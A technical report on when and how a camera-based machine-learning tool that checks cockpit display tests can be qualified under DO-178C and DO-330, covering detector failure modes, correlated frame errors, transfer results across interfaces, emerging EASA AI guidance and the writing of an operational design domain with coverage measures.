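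ARTO discards any frame in which it does not detect exactly two screens. This gives partial protection, because a covered camera would produce no data instead of a clean record. It does not help when the detector recognises the screens but misses the small symbols on them, which is the more likely failure on a new display because a screen is large and simple. A check that a flag is absent is convincing only if the tool has already detected that flag on the same display in similar light.

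Checks for presence have the opposite weakness, since the detector may label an unfamiliar red symbol "red flag" when the required flag is missing.

### Messages that differ by one character

The programs that process the detector's output can fail on another display as well. In ARTO's dictionary correction, the generator messages are similar enough to clear the threshold of 70 for one another, and the published rule, taken literally, selects the first match instead of the best one. Suppose that all four generator messages mentioned by Barbano and colleagues are on the list for the same colour, and that text recognition makes no mistakes. The rule then gives these results:

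| Message on the screen | Similarity to "DC GEN 1" | Message selected |
|---|---|---|
| DC GEN 1 | 100 | DC GEN 1 |
| DC GEN 1-2-3 | 80 | DC GEN 1 |
| DC GEN 2 | 87.5 | DC GEN 1 |
| DC GEN 3 | 87.5 | DC GEN 1 |

This table is inferred from the description of the rule, and Barbano and colleagues report no such error. If the inference is right, a step that expects "DC GEN 1" would pass with any of the four messages on the screen, and a step that expects "DC GEN 2" would fail on a correct display. The developers would probably have noticed the second problem, so the real program may pick the best match instead.

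Picking the best match works only for the display that the list describes. If a team moves the tool to an aircraft with a fourth generator and keeps the old list, "DC GEN 4" has a similarity of 87.5 to three entries, and the program has to return a wrong one. A threshold high enough to reject these matches would also reject a correct eight-character message with one misread character, because its similarity is also 87.5.

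The colour step also uses a fixed list of four colours, and finds the nearest one by comparing amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose another display shows some messages in pure green. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, green is 255 units from both yellow and cyan, and about 361 from red and white. A slight tint in the camera image would decide whether the program searches the yellow list or the cyan list first.

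Barbano and colleagues also use replacement rules, such as one that turns the letter "O" into a zero where the program expects a number. Similar rules can delete special characters that should not appear on the screen. The researchers warn that these rules need caution, because a lost character can change a test's outcome. For example, if one display never shows a minus sign and the next one does, a rule that deletes minus signs, written for the first display, would turn a vertical speed of −500 feet per minute into a climb.

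### Why thirty frames can repeat one error

Under ARTO's 30% rule, nine reports in 30 frames are enough to record an item. Assume for now that the frames are independent and that the detector reports the item in each with probability q. The number of frames with a report, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ 9) = sum from k = 9 to 30 of C(30, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(30 − k)

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 30. If the detector misses a displayed flag in 40% of frames, q is 0.6, and the probability of fewer than nine reports, which would make the rule miss the flag, is only about 0.02%. The same formula covers false reports, with q as the probability of a false flag in a single frame.

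| Error in a single frame | Probability per frame | Probability that the second is wrong, with independent frames | The same, if all 30 frames share the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a real flag | 40% | 0.02% | 40% |
| Misses a real flag | 50% | 0.8% | 50% |
| Reports a false flag | 5% | 0.001% | 5% |
| Reports a false flag | 10% | 0.2% | 10% |

The last column assumes that whatever causes the error lasts for the whole second. The 30 frames are then effectively a single trial, so voting does not reduce the error rate. Partial repetition can be even worse. If the image changes only three times a second, the frames form three groups of ten identical ones. A false flag in one group makes up 33% of the frames, which is enough to record it. With a 10% chance of a false flag in each group, the probability of a false record is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, nearly three times the error rate of a single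 frame.

An unfamiliar font or symbol, or a missing dictionary entry, is the same in every video frame. If the detector cannot recognise display B's red flag, it will miss the flag in all 30 frames of every second. If it labels a harmless red border as a flag, it will probably do so in nearly every frame. ARTO stores the share of frames with a detection as the confidence score, so this false alert would score close to 1, higher than a real alert obscured by glare.

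The 30% threshold applies only to the frames that the software has not discarded. If a pilot's head blocks the view and only three frames remain, one false detection is enough to exceed it. On another display, the software may discard more frames because the detector recognises the screens less reliably, and each remaining error then makes up a larger share of the frames that are left.

### Measured drops on other interfaces and sites

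No one seems to have published results for a display detector trained on one cockpit and tested on another. The nearest evidence comes from computer screens. In *TargetFinder*, Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO models to find buttons, text fields and other elements in screenshots. They used 130 images each from Windows, macOS, Ubuntu Linux and websites, with about 73 elements per image. Their main model, trained on all four sources, reached an F1 score of 0.885 on 52 new screenshots of the same kinds. F1 fell to 0.695 on 71 screenshots of older software and to 0.319 on 100 phone screens, where precision was 29.5% and recall was 34.7%.

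They also trained a separate model for each operating system and tested it on the other two. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training images | Tested on Windows | Tested on Ubuntu | Tested on macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.716 | 0.618 | 0.753 |
| Ubuntu | 0.410 | 0.828 | 0.657 |
| macOS | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

The Windows model did better on macOS than on Windows, but the macOS screenshots were easier. It scored 0.19 lower on them than a model with macOS training, which reached 0.943. Its rectangles also fitted less well on macOS, with an average overlap of 74%, compared with 83% on Windows. This would matter in a cockpit tool that crops the image to the rectangle before reading the text. Transfer also depended on direction. The Windows model kept a fair part of its accuracy on Ubuntu, while the Ubuntu model lost half of its F1 score on Windows.

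This experiment resembles a change of cockpit in several respects. The detectors belong to the same family as ARTO's and are also the smallest size, and using screenshots excludes differences in cameras and light. But each system's final test used only 13 images, and desktop screens are more crowded and varied than flight displays. The scores also measure only whether the rectangle is in the right place, while a cockpit tool needs the right label too. When the label also had to be right, the main model's F1 fell from 0.885 to 0.723, even on familiar systems.

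Training a detector on many images of the wrong displays may not help much. Ben Akouche and colleagues compared their model with OmniParser, a larger model trained on about 67,000 web screenshots, which reached an F1 of only 0.698 on their test images. They attribute this largely to the lack of desktop programs in OmniParser's training data, but also to errors in its automatically generated labels. They chose the test images and labelling rules themselves, which probably favoured their own model. *Explorer* (2025) also reports that detectors trained only on general collections of web or phone screens did very poorly on particular interfaces.

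The clearest measurement of how a change in appearance affects a detector comes from runway detection. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Airbus, trained a detector on 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 airports and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from eight other airports. Average precision, averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, was 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. In one example night photograph, the model returned no rectangles, which would satisfy an absence check. Adding simulated night images to the training data raised the night score to about 43.

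Both test sets came from the same airports, so most of the drop must come from the difference in light. A cockpit screen produces its own light and would not change as much at night as a runway does. The comparison is closer for switches, levers and printed labels, which depend on the room light. The study used Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, so the size of the drop could be different for a YOLO model.

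Bougacha and colleagues isolated the effect of the image source. They generated images of the same landing approaches with five programs, three that use satellite images and two flight simulators, and trained otherwise identical YOLO11 models on different combinations of these sources. The model trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Two of the satellite sources produce similar images, and models trained on one worked reasonably well on the other. A tool trained on a simulator's displays could similarly do poorly on the real equipment, especially if the simulator draws the symbols with different software.

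For instrument reading, the evidence is older and less exact. *Learning to Read Analog Gauges from Synthetic Data* (2023) describes most deep learning methods of the time as short of training data and prone to overfitting to the look of particular gauges. An overfitted model has learned details of its training images that do not hold elsewhere. A gauge-reading model with this problem might find the dial on a new instrument but misread its scale, a mistake that detection scores do not capture.

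### Are cockpit displays standard enough?

The similarity between cockpits reduces, but does not remove, the risk that a detector will fail on a new display. Cockpits vary much less than phones, websites or airports because regulators recommend colours and layouts, and pilots have to be able to move from one aircraft to another. Barbano and colleagues relied on this similarity when they chose a small model. Two software versions of one manufacturer's display may be as similar as the two satellite sources, and a detector for landing gear lights may work unchanged in many cockpits.

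But Ben Akouche and colleagues also had reason to expect transfer, since modern desktop systems tend to follow the same design principles, and they still found large drops in performance. Design principles and regulations exist to help people understand a screen. They leave fonts, line widths and exact shades largely open, and a detector may have learned these details. They also do not always fix the meaning of a colour, as the low-speed cue shows.

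Standardisation can also make some errors harder to notice. If every manufacturer draws warnings as red rectangles with capital letters, a new warning will look like the old ones, and the detector is more likely to mislabel it than to miss it. The result then looks plausible, so an engineer has less reason to check the screen.

Runway markings also follow international standards, but Durand and colleagues still trained their model on all the runways where they expected the aircraft to operate, at 65 airports and their alternates. They call this "healthy" overfitting, because the model will already have been trained on every runway it has to find in service.

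## When the tool must be qualified and what the qualification covers

A detector will sometimes pass a faulty screen, even on the display it was trained for. A team therefore needs grounds for relying on the detector's verdicts, and in civil aviation tool qualification provides them. Whether the team has to qualify a tool depends on how it uses the verdicts, not on whether the tool contains a trained model.

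DO-178C covers the development and verification of airborne software, including when a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 describes how to qualify it. The American body RTCA publishes both standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes them as ED-12C and ED-215. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts them in its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) as one way to comply, but applicants may propose another. EASA harmonised the document with the FAA's circular AC 20-115D as far as practicable.

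### Does anyone check the verdicts?

An applicant, the company seeking approval for the display, must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output. DO-178C requires the applicant to run tests showing that the display software meets its requirements, and to judge the results. A display checker automates the judging. If a person also judges every screen, the applicant relies on that person and does not have to qualify the tool.

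EASA (2026) applies the same logic to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper was written for discussion and has no legal force, but it is EASA's most recent statement on the subject.

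Many reviews do not cover every result. Suppose a test campaign has 1,000 steps and the display is wrong in 20 of them. The tool correctly marks 18 of these as failures and also raises 12 false alarms. An engineer who reviews only the 30 reported failures will confirm the 18 defects and dismiss the false alarms, but will miss the two false passes among the other 970 steps. The team therefore relies on the tool alone for passes, even if its procedures describe the engineer's work as a review. Checking a random 100 of the passes would find at least one of the two false passes only about 20% of the time.

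Independence is harder to judge, because a reviewer who sees a green "pass" beside each image may agree with it out of habit. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has recorded an opinion would be safer. That removes most of the time saving, although the tool may still catch errors that a tired reviewer misses.

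### The three criteria and the five levels

Once a team relies on the verdicts, it has to find the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on three criteria in section 12.2.2 of DO-178C and on the level of the airborne software. EASA's document has the levels but not the wording of the criteria, so anyone drafting a qualification plan should take the wording from the standard itself. The consultant Frédéric Pothon explains the criteria in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), and a separate text by Pothon gives them in roughly these terms:

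- Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A program that generates display code from a design file is an example.
- Criterion 2 applies if the tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and the team also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing something else. That may be another verification activity or a development activity that could affect the airborne software.
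- Criterion 3 applies if the tool could fail to detect an error "within the scope of its intended use" and criterion 2 does not apply.

Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA gives the resulting tool levels in a table for converting qualifications under the older standard, DO-178B:

| | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
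|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Software that shows attitude on both primary displays would be level A under the FAA's severity examples, and software for crew alerts would usually be level C. The aircraft's safety assessment determines the actual level.

A display checker's verdicts never become part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 does not apply. If the verdict only replaces an engineer's visual check of the same screen, criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5, whatever the software level. If the team also argues that nobody needs to review the source code that selects the alerts' colours, because the tool has processed the alerts in tens of thousands of combinations, criterion 2 applies. The same tool, unchanged, then needs TQL-4 for a level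 A display. Pothon explains that criteria 2 and 3 differ only in the certification credit the applicant claims, meaning the required activities that the tool's output is to count towards.

The level is stricter because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch the same error, and a criterion 2 claim removes one of them. A criterion 3 tool needs only TQL-5, even for an attitude display, where a false pass could matter most, because other checks should still catch the defect. That assumption fails if a company uses the same detector for its software tests and its later integration tests, because both sets of tests will miss a flag that the detector cannot recognise.

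TQL-4 is much harder to reach with a trained detector. At that level, written requirements must describe every function of the tool and give more detail about its architecture, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. Requirements for ARTO's 30% rule would be easy to write. A developer could write "report every red flag" for its detector, but nobody can review the detector's roughly 3 million trained parameters line by line against that requirement.

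Pothon describes two alternatives for teams that lack the data for TQL-4. They can keep the other activity and qualify the tool at TQL-5. Or they can start at TQL-5, record how the tool performs in service, and later propose dropping an activity that has never found an error. For a display checker, the value of this record depends on how many defects it includes. If the display's colours were always right, a code review that found no colour errors doesn't show that the tool would have caught one.

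### What DO-330 requires at TQL-5

Most of the TQL-5 objectives are in a table that Pothon describes as the user's part of the standard. For a display checker, the seven objectives come to this:

1. The team establishes that the tool needs qualification and at which level. It normally records this in the plan for software aspects of certification (PSAC), which it submits to the authority.
2. It writes the tool operational requirements, which state what the tool has to do for the test programme.
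3. It installs the tool in the operational environment, here the test laboratory.
4. It reviews the requirements for errors and gaps.
5. It tests the tool against the requirements in that environment.
6. It confirms by review or analysis that the requirements are complete and relevant for the credit it claims.
7. It runs the tool in the laboratory to confirm that it meets every need of the test programme.

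A tool that reads only the characters and colour of an alert could meet all its requirements in step 5 and still fail step 6 as a replacement for the testers Shen describes, because its requirements omit the sounds, the warning lights and the rest of the testers' work. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), which answers industry questions about these standards, says that the requirements have to cover the whole process that the team intends to eliminate, reduce or automate.

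ARTO's dictionary correction would similarly limit the credit. It hides misspellings, so the team could claim credit for checking which message appears but not for checking its spelling.

A team can meet these objectives without any data from the tool's developer. Pothon says the committee intended this because it did not want verification tools to be harder to qualify than under DO-178B. FAS adds that TQL-5 requires quality assurance but not separate tool plans and standards. The team also has to identify and archive the tool version it used.

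DO-330 introduced an objective that is especially useful here, requiring the applicant at every level to analyse the tool's known problems and their possible effect on the operational requirements. For ARTO, these problems include the easily confused generator messages, which a user might have to exclude from the claim. The objective works only if the developer publishes such problems or the user looks for them.

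DO-178B required a verification tool to meet its operational requirements "under normal operational conditions", and Pothon treats TQL-5 as equivalent. Normal conditions are fairly clear for a program that checks source code, but for a camera in a cockpit, somebody has to decide whether they include sunlight, a dimmed screen or a pilot's hand in the picture. At higher levels, the developer's verification tasks include tests with abnormal inputs. A display checker could therefore probably reach TQL-5 without evidence of how it handles an unsuitable image, unless the user writes a requirement for that case.

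Qualification plans must also address determinism, which usually means that a tool gives the same output for the same input. FAS lists the means of ensuring it among the contents of such a plan, and at TQL-5 the applicant may put this information in the PSAC. A detector with fixed parameters will normally give the same result for the same stored image, apart from small numerical differences between processors. But a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, so a flag with a confidence score near the threshold may appear in one run and disappear in the next, even though the display has not changed. Storing the images lets the team repeat the analysis, and repeated recordings of the same screen would show how much the verdict varies.

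### Why the claim covers one use of the tool

DO-178C, as quoted in FAS, defines tool qualification as the process necessary to obtain credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". The applicant names the tool and its purpose in the PSAC for that system. A vendor therefore cannot sell a tool already qualified for every customer, but it can sell documents and test cases that reduce the customer's work.

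DO-330 divides the requirements for a commercial tool between its developer and its user. According to Pothon, the developer writes a general set of requirements and tests the tool against it. The user then adds information and limitations for the particular project and validates the tool against the combined requirements. A scope of use belongs among the user's additions. A company that builds its own vision functions with the Creator in TXT's ARTO Suite would be both the developer and the user of those functions, so it would have to do both parts.

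The environment is part of the claim because the team obtained its test results there. For a source code checker, the environment is mainly a workstation and its operating system. A camera-based display checker also depends on the camera, its position and the light, so the description should include them too. If any of these change, the team has to analyse the effect before it relies on the old qualification.

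DO-178C restricts a tool's qualification to one use. For a trained detector, the evidence supports only that narrow claim, because test results on one display do not establish the detector's error rate on another. The restriction may seem bureaucratic for conventional software. If a source code checker correctly applies a naming rule to one aircraft's program, it will very probably do the same for another program in the same language, because the same few lines of code apply the rule to both.

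Criterion 3's phrase about the scope of intended use is consistent with the same reading. A team judges the consequences of a missed error for the uses it has declared. It can't use the phrase to excuse a false pass on another display, because the qualification doesn't justify using the tool there at all.

### Software tests and aircraft integration tests

The three criteria concern the life cycle of airborne software, but much of ARTO's work is at the level of system integration. Its landing procedure checks whether displays, buttons, lights and the autopilot work together in a simulated aircraft. This kind of integration falls under ARP4754, SAE International's standard for developing aircraft and systems. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes the standard's objectives as black-box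 goals that do not depend on the technology inside the components.

A team cannot simply apply the DO-178C criteria to such tests. The European edition of DO-330, EUROCAE's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2012), can be used in other domains, including systems, but Pothon points out that each domain must first define its own criteria and its own way of choosing a qualification level. For an integration test, the applicant should therefore agree with the authority on whether the tool needs qualification and on what basis. DO-330 would be a sensible starting point. Barbano and colleagues do not discuss tool qualification in their 2024 paper.

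The boundary depends on how the team uses a result, and one test may fall on both sides. In ARTO's landing procedure, text recognition checks whether the altitude has reached 200 feet. If the team uses the result only to show that the aircraft's systems work together, the result is evidence under ARP4754. If the team also uses it to show that the altimeter software meets a requirement, and nobody has checked the screen, the DO-178C criteria apply to that claim.

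### Is DO-330 enough for a tool with a trained model?

There is a reasonable case that a machine-learning test tool can be qualified, at least at TQL-5. DO-330 already allows a team to qualify a commercial tool without seeing its source code, and a neural network is no more opaque to that team than any other closed program. Dmitriev and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022 for airborne machine-learning software. They reviewed the level D objectives and concluded that a network that no longer learns in operation could meet all of them, mainly because level D does not require tracing detailed requirements to the code. Their analysis does not cover test tools, but at both level D and TQL-5 the evidence comes largely from observing what the software does.

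The objection is that observing a network supports weaker conclusions than observing conventional software. Programmers often write one rule for a whole range of inputs, so a few tests can represent the range. A measure called structural coverage reveals any code the tests never reached. In a neural network, practically every input runs through all the code. Dmitriev and colleagues, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage. The code therefore gives a team no reason to believe that the detector will treat an untested image like a tested one.

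Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, also cite a 2021 joint EUROCAE and SAE report that found traditional assurance methods insufficient on their own for machine learning. They do not list DO-330 among the inadequate standards, and the report covers learned functions in aeronautical systems. But the reasons given include dependence on training data quality and behaviour that is hard to predict, and both apply to a display checker.

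Errors are a more practical difficulty. A detector with 98% recall does not meet the requirement "report every red flag", so its developers need a requirement that permits some error rate. Pothon gives no acceptable rate in his account of DO-330, but he reports that the committee wanted tools to be at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. That is a good standard in principle, but to apply it, someone would have to measure how often engineers miss a faulty screen, which neither Shen nor Barbano and colleagues did.

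The existing process looks workable for a display checker at TQL-5 if the authority accepts requirements that include error rates and the test images represent the declared use. The case for additional rules is much stronger at TQL-4, where the applicant also needs evidence about the tool's design.

Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) propose additional criteria in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, but for a different kind of tool, namely software that manages data or trains models for use in an aircraft. For example, a faulty labelling program might mark some runways as roads, and a model trained on those labels would make the same error in flight. Dmitriev and colleagues want to use the qualification of such tools to close some of the gaps in verifying the model itself.

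In a display checker, the trained model is part of the tool, and the system under test may be entirely conventional software. An error in the model can make the tool miss a display defect but cannot introduce one. The proposal therefore does not settle how to qualify a display checker, although the programs that label its images and train its detector can introduce errors in the same way that Dmitriev and colleagues describe.

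According to Pothon, DO-330 requires a program that helps to build another tool to have the same qualification level as that tool if the program could insert an error into it, and TQL-5 if the program could only miss an error. A team that wants TQL-4 for its display checker might therefore also have to qualify its training software. At TQL-5 the question probably does not arise, because it is part of planning the tool's development.

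### The AI texts still in preparation

Most new aviation guidance on machine learning is for models that become part of an aircraft or an air traffic system. A team can borrow ideas from it, but complying with it would not qualify a test tool. The status of each text below comes from the most recent announcements, up to September 2026.

| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, section 12.2 | Whether a tool for airborne software needs qualification, and at which level | Accepted by EASA and the FAA |
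| DO-330 | How to qualify a tool | Accepted by EASA and the FAA |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Learned functions that assist people or work with them in aviation | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds further AI techniques and advanced automation | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal of November 2025 |
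| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development of learned components for aircraft and air traffic systems | Publication planned for the end of 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions across industries, and AI used to develop and verify them | Draft |

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) describes new guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user may not be present, but does not mention test tools. An applicant should not base a qualification on the draft, because EASA may change it after the consultation.

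Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (November 2025) lists "AI-based tools" as a separate line of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the concept paper and the rulemaking on trustworthy AI. Public consultation on that rulemaking began with NPA 2025-07. A second notice was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but in September 2026 EASA listed only the first among its recent publications. Waller's paper also includes EASA's advice to apply a risk-based filter to each tool. That advice is consistent with DO-178C, so a team that follows the present rules is unlikely to be heading in the wrong direction.

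ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, is already behind schedule. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but June slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, give the end of the year. The first edition will cover only learned components at assurance levels C and D. EASA will also initially refuse learned components at levels A and B. These limits apply to components installed on the aircraft, so they do not prevent a team from using a trained detector to test a level A display.

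The two regulators want different things from the new standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the standard focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, statistical confidence in the output and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. So far it has worked case by case, through individual projects. One is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots and has an approved means of compliance at level D. The FAA's list is a useful template for a display checker's requirements, because a team can measure these properties without knowing how the developers trained the detector.

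The closest match in subject is a draft from outside aviation, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The ELISA slides mention that it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and BSI, the British standards body, includes the use of AI to verify safety-related functions in the scope of the series. The drafts are at an early stage. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2026) contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Even after the appendix is published, an applicant would have to persuade the aviation authority to accept it alongside DO-330.

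## Writing the scope and showing that the test data cover it

A qualification claim applies to one declared use of a tool, so the team has to describe that use precisely enough for someone else to test it. Engineers who put trained models into aircraft do this with an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the operating parameters and their ranges. EASA wrote its ODD guidance for aviation systems, not ground test tools, but the method is also a good way to define a tool's scope of use.

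### How aviation engineers define an ODD

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the operational domain from the operational design domain (ODD). The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole system has to work. The ODD covers only the component with the trained model, in more detail, because developers use it to choose training data and to monitor the model's inputs in service. For a display checker, the operational domain is the laboratory and its test programme, and the ODD describes the images that reach the detector. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to get from one to the other.

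*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an operational design domain (ODD) by its parameters, the range each parameter may take and, where relevant, how often each value occurs. Environmental parameters, such as weather, brightness and blur, are external to the system, while operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, are internal to it. System health parameters specify which failures the system has to cope with, such as a broken sensor.

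Their example is a take-off component with an ODD from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They assume there are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the component has to handle the lower ones another way. They also note that heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. The designers either meant to exclude such aircraft or will discover in service that the range was too narrow.

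Setting a separate range for each parameter is not enough, because parameters interact. A speed of zero and an altitude of 15,000 feet may each be within range, but no aircraft stands still on a runway at that altitude. EASA therefore expects the range of one parameter to depend on another where appropriate. Kaakai and colleagues also name the kinds of data that a model may receive, and most of these have a counterpart in display testing.

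| Category | Meaning | Example for a display checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | A cruise display in ordinary laboratory light |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | The lowest permitted screen brightness |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | The lowest brightness with the camera at its greatest distance |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | A page that the scope does not list |
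| Inlier | A data error that looks like an ordinary value | An altitude in metres that someone entered as feet |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because its authors left out a parameter | A new anti-glare coating, if the scope does not mention coatings |

Novelties are the most troublesome, since software that monitors the listed parameters may not detect a change in an unlisted one. Kaakai and colleagues rely mainly on a thorough search for parameters during development. For a display checker, the laboratory technicians probably know best what changes from week to week, so whoever writes the scope should ask them.

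Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, trace one ODD from the aircraft level to the image level for a detector that finds the runway during a landing. The system's ODD was already fairly exact, with the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and rolled by at most 10 degrees. But their first ODD for the detector was "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which they call unexploitable.

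They then narrowed the ODD. The runway had to have standard threshold stripes and be fully visible, and the aircraft could be on the approach to only one runway. They also limited it to clear daylight, because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. When they later added a flight simulator that could, they no longer needed this limit. Similarly, a team that has no images of a dimmed screen for its display checker should be willing to collect some or take dimmed screens out of the scope.

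### A specimen scope

If a vendor gives a tool's scope as "cockpit displays", a tester cannot tell whether this includes head-up displays, old cathode-ray screens or a prototype with unfinished software. Nobody can draw a fair sample from such a scope or say which conditions the sample lacks. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (2025), ODD definitions are often too ambiguous for anyone to check whether a dataset contains the conditions they name.

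The scope below is for a detector that checks one invented primary flight display. The values are examples, not recommendations.

| Item | Within scope | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Primary flight display, part number 7310-02, software version 4.1.3 | Do not run the tool |
| Page | Test steps for the normal flight page, full screen | An engineer checks the step |
| Symbols | Airspeed and altitude tapes with their readouts; low-speed band; failure flags ATT, SPD, ALT, HDG and V/S | An engineer checks the symbol |
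| Fonts and colours in the design | Font set B, characters 4–7 mm high; colour table revision C | Do not run the tool |
| Simulated flight | Taxi to landing, 0–250 knots, up to 25,000 feet, bank up to 45 degrees | An engineer checks the step |
| Screen brightness | 40–250 candelas per square metre, measured on a white test patch | Adjust the screen and repeat the step |
| Room light at the screen | 50–400 lux, but at most 150 lux if the screen is below 100 candelas per square metre | Adjust the light and repeat the step |
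| Camera | Model K2, 25 mm lens, fixed focus and exposure, 30 frames per second | Do not run the tool |
| Mounting | 70–80 cm from the screen, within 5 degrees of straight on, with a clear view | Remount the camera and repeat the reference test |
| Permitted checks | Presence, absence and colour of a listed flag, in steps that expect at most one flag; airspeed and altitude readouts; the speed at which the low-speed band starts | An engineer makes the check |
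| Exclusions | Spelling, faults shorter than one second, smoothness of movement, sounds | An engineer makes the check |

The rows for fonts, colours and symbols refer to the display's design, not to what is on the screen. If the scope required the speed flag to appear in red, a fault that turned it amber would put the display out of scope, and the tool might withhold its verdict on a defect it should find. The limit of one flag likewise applies to the expected state, because a faulty display may show three. Designers may exclude failures from an aircraft system's ODD, but a display checker's ODD has to include failures of the display. The only failures it can exclude are those of the tool's own equipment, such as a dirty lens.

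Every condition also needs a way to measure it. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025) provides one for a hypothetical detector that finds F-15 and F-16 fighters behind a tanker aircraft. It refines "clear and cloudy sky" into sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons, then classifies each image by its average brightness. Average brightness would work badly for a flight display, because it also changes when the aircraft pitches up and more of the attitude indicator turns blue. A light meter beside the screen is more reliable.

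Without the last column, people under time pressure will run the tool anyway and argue about the result later. Software can easily enforce some of these conditions at run time, while others need a person with a checklist. The team can copy the whole table into the tool operational requirements, which already need a description of the environment.

### Covering the parameters and the risky combinations

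In its concept paper, EASA expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" for trained components in aviation systems, with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Cappi and colleagues call a dataset complete if it covers the ODD according to stated criteria, and representative if it covers the full range of each parameter and the values occur in the specified proportions.

The concept paper does not settle how a team demonstrates completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure. The team first combines closely related parameters where this is safe, and works out which of the rest depend on each other. It then removes the combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety, and divides each remaining range into intervals, with finer intervals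 where errors would matter more. Finally, it calculates

coverage = required combinations with at least one test case / all required combinations

Coverage has to reach 1. Until it does, the calculation lists the missing combinations, and the team runs more tests to cover them. Stefani and colleagues tried this on a collision avoidance system, using 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The procedure removed about 60% of the combinations.

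For the specimen scope, a team might divide screen brightness into three intervals, room light into three and camera distance into two. With six expected flag states (no flag or one of the five flags), this gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 108 combinations. The scope excludes the lowest brightness interval with the two higher room light intervals, which removes 24 combinations and leaves 84.

The procedure applies only to parameters whose values have an order, such as brightness. Stefani and colleagues leave pure categories for separate treatment. Many of a display checker's parameters are categories, including the flags, pages and colours, and the safe solution is to list each one and never merge them. A team could merge ordered parameters, for example by replacing screen brightness and room light with a single contrast parameter, but two images with equal contrast may differ in glare or camera noise.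 Stefani and colleagues recommend checking that such a merger has not hidden any dangerous behaviour.

One test case per combination is a low standard. A test set of 84 images could have full coverage even if the detector failed on a second image of every combination. Stefani and colleagues state that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. The team should therefore take many more images of the combinations that look risky, such as the smallest characters at the greatest camera distance, an amber symbol on a dimmed screen, and a flag beside another red symbol.

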